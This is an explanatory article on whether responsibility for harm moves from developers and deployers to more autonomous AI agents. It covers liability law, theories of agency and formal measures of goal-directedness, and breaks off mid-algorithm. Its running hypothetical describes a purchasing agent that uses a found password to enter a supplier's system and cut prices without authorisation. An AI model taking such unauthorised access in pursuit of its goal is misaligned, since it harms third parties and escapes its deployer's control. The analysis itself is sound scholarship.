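# Degrees of Agency and Responsibility for Harm Caused by AI Agents

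## The argument that responsibility shifts to more autonomous AI

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions through software tools to reach a goal, with limited step-by-step direction from a person. Companies use AI agents to write code, answer customers, book travel and buy supplies. An agent with the access to do this work can also delete a database, pay the wrong invoice or leak customer records, and someone must then decide who is responsible for the harm. Moral philosophers study what makes anyone responsible for an outcome, while courts and legislators address the question because injured parties want compensation.

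The argument is that the more an AI system decides for itself, the less sense it makes to treat it as a tool of the people behind it, and the less those people are responsible for what it does. The European Parliament accepted the first part of this argument in its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). According to the legal publisher JD Supra, Parliament thought that growing autonomy makes a robot less of a simple tool of its maker, owner or user, and took this as a reason to ask for new liability rules. Air Canada came close to making the second part of the argument when a passenger brought a claim over a chatbot's wrong advice on bereavement fares. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, the Canadian tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was "a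 separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the suggestion.

### The parties, and a fictional case

The developer is the organisation that builds or trains the system. The deployer puts it to use, sets its task and decides what it can access. The deployer often gives the instructions too, but when a bank offers an AI agent to its customers, the bank is the deployer and the customer giving the instructions is the user.

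Real supply chains are longer than this. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes for companies that deploy agents, lists model developers, firms that sell platforms or finished agent products, makers of the tools through which agents reach other systems, deploying organisations and end users. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports in *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that a later revision also separated the role of platform providers from that of the companies that build systems and apps. "Developer" can stand for everyone who helps build or supply an agent until the differences among them matter.

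*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes an agent as working inside a "nested set of instructions": developers set safeguards and standing limits, and other people give it tasks within them. These choices determine what IMDA calls the agent's action-space, meaning the systems it may access and what it may do in them, and its autonomy, meaning how far it decides when and how to act.

A fictional case gives the argument something to work on. A retailer licenses a purchasing agent from a software vendor and tells it to cut supply costs. While looking for savings the agent finds a password to a supplier's system, logs in and lowers the prices. Nobody at the vendor or the retailer asked for this or knew about it. The vendor is the developer, the retailer is the deployer and also the user, and the supplier has lost money. (Cases of this general kind are no longer hypothetical, as the July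 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made plain.)

### Four things "responsible" can mean

When the supplier asks who is responsible, it could be asking at least four questions, which can have different answers. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) explains the differences most fully, building on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

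The supplier may be asking what caused the loss. The purchasing agent caused it in the sense that a storm can cause a flood. Porter and colleagues require only that something be *a* cause, and it counts as one if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The agent's login meets this standard, as do the retailer's instruction and the act of whoever left the password where the agent could find it.

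Asking who is responsible may mean asking who owes an explanation. The retailer's head of purchasing chose the agent's goal and approved its access, so the supplier can reasonably ask her why, and she owes an answer even if all her choices were sensible.

A question about responsibility may be about who deserves blame. Suppose the vendor's engineers had watched the agent use stray passwords during testing and had released it anyway. They could have done otherwise, they could foresee what might happen, and they fell short of the care that people owe one another. Those are roughly Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame. If the engineers had not seen this behavior in testing, the case for blaming them would be much weaker, although what they built would be just as much a cause of the loss.

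Or the supplier may want to know who owes compensation or should face punishment. A court might order the vendor to pay under a rule that ignores blame, so the company could owe the money even if its engineers were decent and careful.

Causing a harm is necessary for blame and, for the most part, for legal liability, but it is never enough for either. Porter and colleagues stress this distinction because investigators who confuse cause with blame become reluctant to look for causes. They cite guidance for patient-safety investigations in the English health service that advises against using the word "cause".

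Writers in this field use "accountability" and "responsibility" in different senses. Porter and colleagues use "accountability" for deserving blame, while Di Stasio, Buda and Primiero (2026), in *Criteria for a theory of functional responsibility for AI as sociotechnical systems*, use it for owing an explanation. Engineers also use "responsibility" for a task attached to a role. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, makes it the AI agent's "responsibility" to reject false results from its tools. Porter and colleagues accept that AI systems have tasks, but deny that they can have moral or legal duties, deserve blame or owe compensation. They point out that no legal system treats an AI as a legal person, and they hold that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. Anyone who thinks that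 blame can pass from people to an AI agent has to reject at least the claim that AI systems are not moral agents.

### Fault, negligence and strict liability

In a criminal case the state prosecutes and seeks punishment. In a civil case the injured party sues, usually for money, and typically has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not. Most liability of either kind depends on fault, a legal failing in what the defendant did or had in mind. The most serious form is intent. Next is recklessness, which means unreasonably taking a known risk. Negligence, or carelessness, is the form of fault that people most often allege when they sue over accidents.

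To win a negligence claim, the supplier would have to show that the retailer owed it a duty of care, that the retailer breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss was of a kind the duty covers. The outcome would depend largely on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable company in the retailer's position would have expected harm of that kind.

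The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considers a harder case in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). A household robot, designed to avoid hurting people and harmless in an enormous number of tests, injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. Even a very small risk can count as foreseeable, and the exact way the injury happens need not be foreseeable. This weakens any argument by the makers that they could not have foreseen the harm. But if they took every reasonable precaution, they breached no duty, and the family may have nobody to hold liable in negligence.

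Under strict liability, a defendant cannot avoid liability that way, because the injured party does not have to prove fault. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, strict liability applies to certain products, owners of dangerous animals and other abnormally dangerous activities. Under vicarious liability, one party, usually an employer, pays for a wrong committed by another, usually an employee.

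Autonomy makes rules that depend on fault harder to apply. A defendant can try to show that an intervening cause, meaning a later and independent event, broke the chain between its conduct and the harm. The Law Commission expects that defendants may describe an AI system's unpredicted output as such a cause. Many criminal offences are also harder to apply because they require that a person knew or intended something, and in the purchasing case no person knew about the login.

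### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Agency, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, comes in degrees.
2. AI agents have more and more of it, and observers can establish that they do.
3. Responsibility follows agency: the more of an agent something is, the more responsible it is for what it does.
4. Responsibility for a harm is a fixed sum, so whatever share the AI agent gains, people lose.

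Conclusion: as AI agents become more autonomous, developers and deployers answer for less.

Premise 1 sounds like common sense. A thermostat has at most a trace of agency, a dog has a good deal, and an adult human has more. Practical guidance on AI already grades autonomy, one component of agency, in steps. IMDA describes four arrangements. In the first, a person approves everything the agent proposes. In the second, the agent needs approval only at significant steps, and in the third, only at critical steps or after a failure. In the fourth, the agent works alone and someone may audit the results afterwards.

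Premise 2 makes two claims. The first is that AI systems are becoming more autonomous. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) states that developers are turning to agents that operate with little human intervention. The second claim, which the argument also needs, is that someone can tell how much agency a given system has. If a vendor asked a court to reduce its share of responsibility because its product had a high degree of agency, the court would want evidence, and a sales brochure describing the product as "autonomous" would be poor evidence.

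Premise 3 is appealing because it matches how people treat one another. Parents hold a sixteen-year-old to a higher standard than a six-year-old, and a manager with wide discretion answers for more than a clerk who follows a script. If an AI agent moves from the clerk's position towards the manager's, it seems consistent to hold it responsible for more too. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes an AI agent as an "actor" in society and no longer a mere tool, which is a natural first step towards this conclusion. The premise applies most naturally to blame. Applying it to causation would be odd, since storms cause a lot of harm without having any agency.

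Premise 4 does the arithmetic. Let *D*, *P* and *A* be the shares of responsibility that belong to the developer, the deployer and the AI agent, and let *T* be the total for the harm:

*D* + *P* + *A* = *T*

If *T* is constant, any rise in *A* requires an equal fall in *D* + *P*. Suppose that the vendor and the retailer would each bear 50 out of 100 units of responsibility if the purchasing program merely compared prices. If the program is enough of an agent to bear 30 units itself, 70 remain for the two companies. The equation does not determine how the reduction of 30 is divided between them. The vendor's share might fall by 30 while the retailer's stays the same, so the conclusion holds for developers and deployers together but not necessarily for each.

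The argument needs premise 4 because, without it, the purchasing agent could take on responsibility of its own while the vendor and the retailer kept all of theirs. People who write about AI readily talk about shares of responsibility, though they may not mean that the total is fixed. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), for example, says that developers' design choices change the "relative levels of responsibility" of users, developers and the AI, but it also maintains that humans stay at least partly responsible. A related assumption is that a machine gains autonomy only as people lose control. Di Stasio and colleagues report that philosophers often take this for granted, but they dispute it themselves.

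Some people argue that an AI agent's autonomy shifts responsibility away from humans without making the agent itself responsible. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) states: "Since the AI's actions are autonomous, the user is not directly responsible." If the manufacturer is not responsible either, the result is a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but no one meets the conditions for it. The intervening-cause defence is similar, because it breaks the link between the company and the harm without requiring the company to show that the software deserves blame.

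### Who gains from the conclusion and who fears it

Developers and deployers have the clearest interest in arguing that responsibility shifts to more autonomous AI, because the argument, if accepted, would reduce their liability and lead others to judge them less harshly. Porter and colleagues warn that companies may hide behind the complexity and independence of their AI systems, and that talk of transferring moral duties to the technology helps them do so.

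Employees who work beside these systems also have a stake, and a more sympathetic one. After an accident, people tend to blame the nearest human, such as the safety driver in an automated car or the doctor who followed a program's advice, even when others further up the chain made worse mistakes. Workers in that position might welcome any theory that moves some of the blame elsewhere. Porter and colleagues would move it to the individuals and institutions upstream, not to the machine.

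The debate over California's AB 316 is the clearest record of who fears the conclusion that responsibility shifts to more autonomous AI. The bill stops defendants in civil cases from pleading that an AI autonomously caused the harm, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Child-safety groups sponsored it, and labour unions and the state's consumer attorneys supported it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), one sponsor, the Organization for Social Media Safety, did not want to wait decades while social media companies tested the theory that AI should bear responsibility instead of the company. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), published by the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, Krell, who wrote the bill, spoke of cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm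 or suicide.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee worried that a company with immunity would have less financial reason to test and monitor its product than one that expects to pay for harm. The committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming the AI, so the bill was a precaution.

The bill's opponents did not publicly defend the conclusion. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce wrote that they understood the aim of stopping defendants from absolving themselves in this way. They objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on foreseeability or on comparative fault, which divides fault among the parties in percentages. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) records that senators amended the text in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained open.

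Injured parties have the most to lose when responsibility shifts to an AI agent. The supplier in the purchasing case cannot sue the agent, which has no legal personality, so nobody pays for whatever share of responsibility passes to it. The danger grows when several agents trigger one another's actions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes responsibility in such cases as spreading across owners, users and designers until it is hard to attribute clearly. Some writers therefore want AI agents to bear responsibility so that the injured party has someone or something to pursue, whereas a defendant wants this to reduce their own liability. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the option of sanctioning the AI itself when its owner has died and the agent keeps running, or when the owner hides behind anonymous shell companies.

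## Agency as a matter of degree

The thermostat, the dog and the adult human are easy to rank by agency because each exceeds the one before it in nearly every respect. AI systems are harder to rank. A chess engine looks many moves ahead but can only play chess, while a thermostat never looks ahead but changes the temperature of a real room. Deciding which is more of an agent requires an account of agency. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several, and the plausibility of premise 1 depends on which one is used.

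### Agency as an aid to prediction

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises the three stances that the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought people could take to predict what a system will do. People who take the physical stance base their predictions on the system's physical makeup, and those who take the design stance base them on what it was designed to do. Those who take the intentional stance treat the system as having beliefs and desires, and expect it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. For Dennett, a system is an agent to the extent that the intentional stance predicts its behaviour.

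In one of Dennett's examples, a chess program's opponent could never trace the processor's state in time, but can predict many of the program's moves by assuming that it wants to capture a queen. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) contrasts this with a pocket calculator. Saying that a calculator wants to get its sums right doesn't improve anyone's predictions, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out or restoring.

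Dennett's account supports premise 1 because the intentional stance can help a little or a lot. But the account also seems to make agency depend on who is predicting. An engineer with a wiring diagram does not need to say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, while a tenant may find this the quickest way to understand it. Dung replies that these minimal goals are objective patterns of behavior, which the intentional stance helps people notice but does not create.

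Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define agency without referring to beliefs or desires. They count a system as an agent if it is interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to look at. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, illustrate this with a program that screens job applications. The program counts as an agent for an observer who sees only CVs going in and ratings coming out, because at that level it reacts, sorts applications by itself and learns from the data. An observer who can also see the algorithm may find only a fixed procedure running on new data.

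At any one level of abstraction, a system either meets these criteria or doesn't, so they don't provide the degrees of agency that premise 1 needs. They may also be too broad. Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that the tentacles of an octopus meet all three criteria, but few people would call a tentacle an agent in its own right. Floridi and Sanders also wanted a notion of moral agency that does not require free will, mental states or responsibility. On their view, the CV program can be a moral agent without being responsible for anything, because its ratings can do good or evil.

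### Several dimensions in place of one

Most recent writers on AI agents have replaced a single test for agency with a list of properties, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) name four that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which it affects the world with no person in between.

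Chan and colleagues use a literature review to illustrate degrees of agency. With a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers and writes up the results. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest, and the user may not be able to specify which papers are relevant. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they do a fixed job and affect only the product in front of them, so in this scheme they are autonomous but lack agency.

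Dung proposes five dimensions of agency: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality, by which he means acting for reasons. Each has lower and higher grades. A system with low-grade goal-directedness may have learned only which actions tend to succeed. At the higher grade, a system represents the outcomes of its possible actions, assigns each a value, and chooses accordingly. Dung treats some goal-directedness as necessary for agency, so a robot that moved at random would not be an agent, even though it might move about and knock things over without help.

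Researchers have not settled on one list of the capacities that make up agency. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use seven, including learning and the ability to represent the environment. *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a 2026 review of 21 scholarly works, adds coordination with other agents. Writers also define autonomy differently. Dung denies that ChatGPT has even minimal autonomy, because it does nothing until someone sends it a prompt, and he reserves high autonomy for systems that rely more on what they learn than on what their designers built in. Other writers grade autonomy by how little supervision a system needs, which gives ChatGPT a higher rating.

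### Scoring four systems

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers the easiest scheme to apply, because it defines levels from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions.

- **Autonomy** is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. The levels come from the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars.
- **Efficacy** is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. The level depends on how large the effects are and on whether the environment is simulated, physical, or "mediated", which means that the system affects the world only through people.
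- **Goal complexity** runs from one goal pursued directly (level 1), through many subgoals that the system has to balance and put in order (level 4), to setting goals of its own (level 5).
- **Generality** runs from a single task to the full range of human cognitive work.

The table applies these definitions to four kinds of system and adds the scores that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves gave to a Waymo driverless car.

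| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chess engine | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Customer-service chatbot | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Long-running coding agent | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The thermostat does one simple job, so it is at level 1 on three of the dimensions. It scores 3 on efficacy because its effects are small but it acts on a physical room with no person in between. The chess engine has the same scores that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. It chooses its own moves, but they affect only the game.

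The chatbot in the table answers questions about one company's services and passes refunds and complaints to staff. It does most of its work alone and depends on people for the critical decisions, which is roughly the definition of level 3 for autonomy. Its efficacy is lower because customers have to act on what it tells them. The coding agent works for many hours on a software project and stops only when it needs a permission it lacks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, scores of 3, 3, 4 and 3 when it had tools to use, and the coding agent earns one more level of autonomy for working so long unsupervised. (A stronger model might also deserve more than a 3 for generality.)

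Dung proposes that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By that rule, the coding agent has more agency than the thermostat, the chess engine or the chatbot, and the chatbot has more than the chess engine. But the rule cannot rank the thermostat against the chess engine, because each scores higher than the other on at least one dimension. It also cannot rank the coding agent against the Waymo car, because the car has more efficacy and the coding agent has more generality.

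To rank such pairs, someone has to decide how much each dimension counts. If *w* stands for the weight on a dimension, a system's total is

*w*<sub>A</sub> × autonomy + *w*<sub>E</sub> × efficacy + *w*<sub>C</sub> × goal complexity + *w*<sub>G</sub> × generality

With equal weights of 1, the chess engine scores 7 and the thermostat 6. If efficacy counts double, the thermostat scores higher, 9 to 8. The engine scores higher only when 2*w*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>C</sub> is greater than 2*w*<sub>E</sub>, and nothing about either machine determines whether it is. Adding the scores at all is questionable, because the levels only rank systems. Nobody has shown that the step from 1 to 2 on autonomy is worth the same as that step on generality.

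Oddly, a thermostat matches a coding agent on efficacy, which probably means that the scale overweights physical effects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their efficacy levels as rough guidance and expect the weightings to need adjustment. They also note that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. When the retailer's purchasing agent found the supplier's password, its efficacy rose although its software had not changed. A vendor that calls its product highly agentic may therefore be partly describing the access its customer allowed.

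### A threshold for intentional action

Many philosophers of action would reject all of these scales. *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) describes a tradition, associated with Elizabeth Anscombe, Michael Bratman and Donald Davidson, that links agency to intentional action. For Davidson, behavior is action only if the agent does it intentionally and for reasons, and the right beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. The last condition excludes accidents. In one of Davidson's examples, a climber wants to be rid of the man he is holding on a rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His desire caused the fall, but he did not let go intentionally.

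Fritz and colleagues, who hold that only humans are agents, give a simpler contrast between a woman opening a window to air the room and a gust of wind blowing it open. People explain the first event by her purpose and the second by what happened just before it. Philosophers in this tradition would ask whether the purchasing agent's login was more like the woman's act or the gust.

Longin thought in 2020 that no AI system had the mental states that Davidson requires, because any meaning in its internal states came from its developers. Dung reports a more generous view from the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who argues that some systems trained by trial and error act for reasons, meaning that they act on facts that count in favor of their actions. These systems represent what each action would lead to and how valuable that would be, and choose on that basis. Dung replies that this amounts only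 to the higher grade of goal-directedness. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether a less sophisticated system could act for reasons in some other way.

Even if agency requires acting for reasons, people who meet that threshold can have agency to different degrees, since some plan further ahead than others. Anything below the threshold has no agency. If no current AI system acts for reasons, then a coding agent has no more agency than a thermostat, and longer tasks and better tools would not necessarily change that.

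Longin objects that such a strict standard cannot describe obvious differences between machines, and that it also fits people badly because most everyday human action is automatic. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because a driver who changes gear without thinking can still say why she did it. Longin proposes instead a series of kinds of agency, from the minimal kind to Davidson's, with capacities like those of young children in between.

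### Agency as a social status

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular settings, rather than something a system has in any quantity. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who writes that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured", and they criticise Chan and colleagues for writing as though it could increase. In a 2024 study they cite, some people who talked with a chatbot afterwards regarded it as an agent and others did not.

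Disagreement of this kind is weak evidence that there is no fact about how much agency a system has. People also disagree about how dangerous a dog is, even though some dogs are more dangerous than others. And even if agency is a social status, it can still come in degrees, as military rank does.

On Timaite and Castelle's relational view, agency is inseparable from social accountability, so treating something as an agent partly means holding it to account. If they are right, it would be circular to argue that the purchasing agent should answer for the login because it has a high degree of agency. Like Porter and colleagues, they suspect that companies stand to gain from talk of AI agency.

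### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues start from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer can apply each of these four conditions only after making a choice that the system does not determine. They call a set of such choices a reference frame.

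The problem is clearest with goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees perfectly fits the description "has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock fits "has the goal of rolling downhill". To dismiss these goals as meaningless, an observer needs a further principle, such as Dennett's test of whether talk of goals is useful. The same problem arises with adaptation. Whether a fixed rule that gives a different output for each input is adaptive depends on whether the observer counts any change of output or only changes to the rule.

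The boundary drawn around the agent matters most in the purchasing case. If the agent includes its instruction to cut costs and the access the retailer gave it, the login seems to originate inside the agent. If the agent is only the vendor's model, the instruction and the access are outside influences that came from the retailer. The vendor, the retailer and the supplier would each have reasons to prefer a particular boundary.

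Agency can depend on a frame of reference and still come in degrees. A train's speed also depends on the frame, but observers who share a frame can agree that one train is faster than another. Abel and colleagues also claim more than they need to when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. They mention usefulness as a possible way to choose, and an investigator has good reason to treat the retailer's permissions as a separate cause when asking whose decisions made the login likely. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

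### Which version of premise 1 survives

Premise 1 could mean that agency is a single quantity, like weight, and that every system has some amount of it. Only Dennett's account comes close to supporting that reading. The multi-dimensional accounts support a weaker version, in which the capacities that make up agency each come in degrees, and one system is more of an agent than another when it has at least as much of every capacity and more of some. This version holds even if agency is frame-dependent, as long as everyone compares systems within the same frame. Davidson's followers can still deny that it applies to current AI, and Timaite and Castelle would deny that it describes the systems at all.

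The weaker version may not be enough for the argument about responsibility, because some of these capacities have little to do with blame. Dung notes that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, lack efficacy but score high on every other dimension. If such a person used eye movements to order a theft, nobody would think the paralysis made the order less blameworthy. Acting for reasons seems much closer to what blame requires, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme has no dimension for it, so a system could be rated level 5 on all four of their scales without anyone checking whether it acts for reasons.

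"Autonomy" has two senses that are easy to confuse. Tollon, a philosopher, discusses a distinction that Johnson and Noorman drew in 2014 between the engineer's sense, acting without substantial human control, and the moral sense, which philosophers have traditionally used as a basis for responsibility. AI agents plainly have more autonomy in the engineer's sense than earlier software did, but showing that they have any in the moral sense requires a separate argument.

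Chan and colleagues, who did much to popularise talk of increasing agency, argue that attributing agency to an AI system "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans". They compare the people behind such a system to an employer, who can be liable for negligently hiring someone who causes harm, even though the employee is a full agent.

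## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored the Waymo car and other systems by reading definitions and using their judgement. A court would want a firmer measure, and premise 2 assumes that an observer could provide one. Computer scientists have tried to calculate one component of agency, goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it is pursuing a goal explains or predicts its behaviour. Goal-directedness is suited to calculation because a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, can represent a goal. Most proposals start from Dennett's intentional stance and are attempts to measure how much it helps to treat a system as an agent.

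### Agents and devices

Someone watching a system move around can describe it as a device, using a table of reactions such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". Or they can describe it as an agent that usually takes the best step towards some goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculated how probable each kind of description makes the moves that the system actually made. If both kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

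*P*(agent | moves) = *P*(moves | agent) / [*P*(moves | agent) + *P*(moves | device)]

They tested this with a triangle on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions covered every way of reacting to the square ahead and the previous move. The agent descriptions covered the four balloons as goals, with different error rates. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was practically zero. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability was about 99.9%. The probability was also close to 100% when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, because no simple table of reactions would have produced that route.

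In one example from Orseau and colleagues, the result depended on what the observer assumed about agents. The triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The agent description fitted these moves much better if the observer allowed for agents that change their minds, but the device description fitted better if the observer assumed that agents stick to one goal. The researchers accept this dependence and call their result a subjective probability.

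The result is also a degree of confidence that a system is an agent, not a measure of how much agency it has. For example, a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps had an 8% probability of being an agent. A vendor could not use such a figure to show that its new product has more agency than its old one.

### Adapting to a changed world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm, for example, would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper argues that a method which considers only what a system actually does could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be the right size to block a pipe, because it would be perfectly suited to stopping the water.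 The rock does not meet the paper's definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and ice on the floor makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. An experimenter changes the cheese's position to be usually on the left and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse starts going left, the position of the cheese has influenced its policy. With enough such experiments, an algorithm can identify which variables in a causal model are decisions and which are the objectives behind them.

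A thermostat is not an agent under this definition, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by trial and error. The training process adapts, but the finished policy generally does not, because it is frozen once training ends. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

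This result would be awkward for a vendor that wanted to shift responsibility to its product, since the vendor runs that process. An agent built on a language model is harder to classify. The model's weights are frozen too, but a purchasing agent would probably stop pressing the "order" button if told in its instructions that the button now cancels orders, so it might pass the test within a single task. Even so, the test only sorts systems into agents and non-agents, while premise 2 needs a scale of agency.

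### A ratio of likelihoods

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from different ways of generating a policy. One is to choose every action at random. Another is to invent a random reward function, which says how good each situation or move is, and then find a near-optimal policy for it. They also use a stricter version in which only a few situations earn a reward, so that a successful policy has to look many steps ahead. The goal-directedness *G* of a policy π is the ratio of its likelihoods under a more and a less goal-directed method:

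*G*(π) = *P*(π | more goal-directed method) / *P*(π | less goal-directed method)

Nobody can calculate these likelihoods directly for a large system, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate the probability *p* that a policy came from the more goal-directed method. If both methods are equally likely beforehand, *G* equals *p*/(1 − *p*). For example, if *p* is 0.8, *G* is 4.

In artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, the most informative clue was whether a policy let the system stay where it was. High-scoring policies did this less often and kept more states within reach. For Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B, the researchers had to use a looser analogy. They trained some copies on a signal from one random token (a word or part of a word) in each text and others on a signal from every token. A classifier using the models' internal activations could tell the two kinds apart,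 even when the copies had trained on a different set of maths problems.

The language-model experiment shows that a classifier can detect how sparse the training signal was. It is much less clear that a model trained on one token per text is more goal-directed than a model trained on every token. Xu and Rivera describe the evidence as preliminary.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines the most fully worked-out measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), for causal models. Under MEG, a system's decisions are more goal-directed with respect to a utility function the better they can be predicted by assuming that the system is optimising that function.

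The hypothesis has to allow for mistakes, or a single slip would refute it. MEG therefore uses a whole family of predictions, one for each level of success that a system could reach. At each level, the prediction is the policy that achieves exactly that much utility on average and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is the measure of randomness.) This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. The score is the accuracy of the best prediction in the family, minus the accuracy of guessing at random:

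MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max<sub>π\*</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ<sub>*D*</sub> ( log π\*(*D* | *I*<sub>*D*</sub>) − log(1/*n*<sub>*D*</sub>) ) ]

Here *U* is the utility function, π is the system's actual policy and π\* ranges over the family of predictions. The sum covers every decision *D*, where *I*<sub>*D*</sub> is the information available at that decision and *n*<sub>*D*</sub> is the number of options. E<sub>π</sub> is the average over what the system actually does. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits.

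Suppose that the purchasing agent repeatedly chooses between two offers and takes the cheaper one 90% of the time. The candidate goal is a low price. Each prediction in the family gives some probability to the cheaper offer, and the best one gives it 0.9. Its average log accuracy is

0.9 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 + 0.1 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 ≈ −0.47

A random guess has a log accuracy of log<sub>2</sub> 0.5 = −1. The agent's score for each choice is the difference, about 0.53 bits. The table shows how the score changes with the agent's reliability.

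| How often the agent takes the cheaper offer | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 0% | 1 |

An agent that is right four times out of five gets little more than a quarter of the maximum. An agent that always takes the dearer offer gets full marks, because price predicts its choices perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can give a minus sign to systems that do worse than chance. (They use natural logarithms, so their figure for the 80% case is 0.19 out of a possible 0.69.)

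MEG provably has three properties that a measure of goal-directedness should have. Changing the units of utility, say from pounds to pence, does not change the score. The score is zero for purely random choices and reaches its maximum when the system follows the only optimal policy or the only worst one. A system also scores zero for any goal that it cannot affect, so a purchasing agent cannot be goal-directed towards good weather.

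The maximum score depends on the number of decisions. One choice between two offers allows a score of up to 1 bit, and ten such choices allow up to 10 bits. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence, and a longer record can contain more evidence. An agent that works all week can score higher than one that works for an hour simply because it makes more choices.

If the system's goal is unknown, the observer can pick the variables that the goal might concern and take the highest score for any utility function of those variables. In the purchasing case, a result proved by MacDermott and colleagues implies that if the agent can affect the retailer's costs only through the prices in the supplier's system, this version of the measure must give it at least as high a score for controlling those prices as for controlling costs. The measure cannot show whether the agent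 lowered the prices for their own sake or to save money.

#### Calculating the score

An algorithm can compute the goal-directedness score step by step when a system makes decisions in sequence and can observe the current state of its environment.

1. Start with a guess at the system's rationality, a number β. Zero means random choice, and a large positive number means nearly perfect pursuit of the goal.
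2. Work backwards from the last decision to find the prediction that goes with this β.
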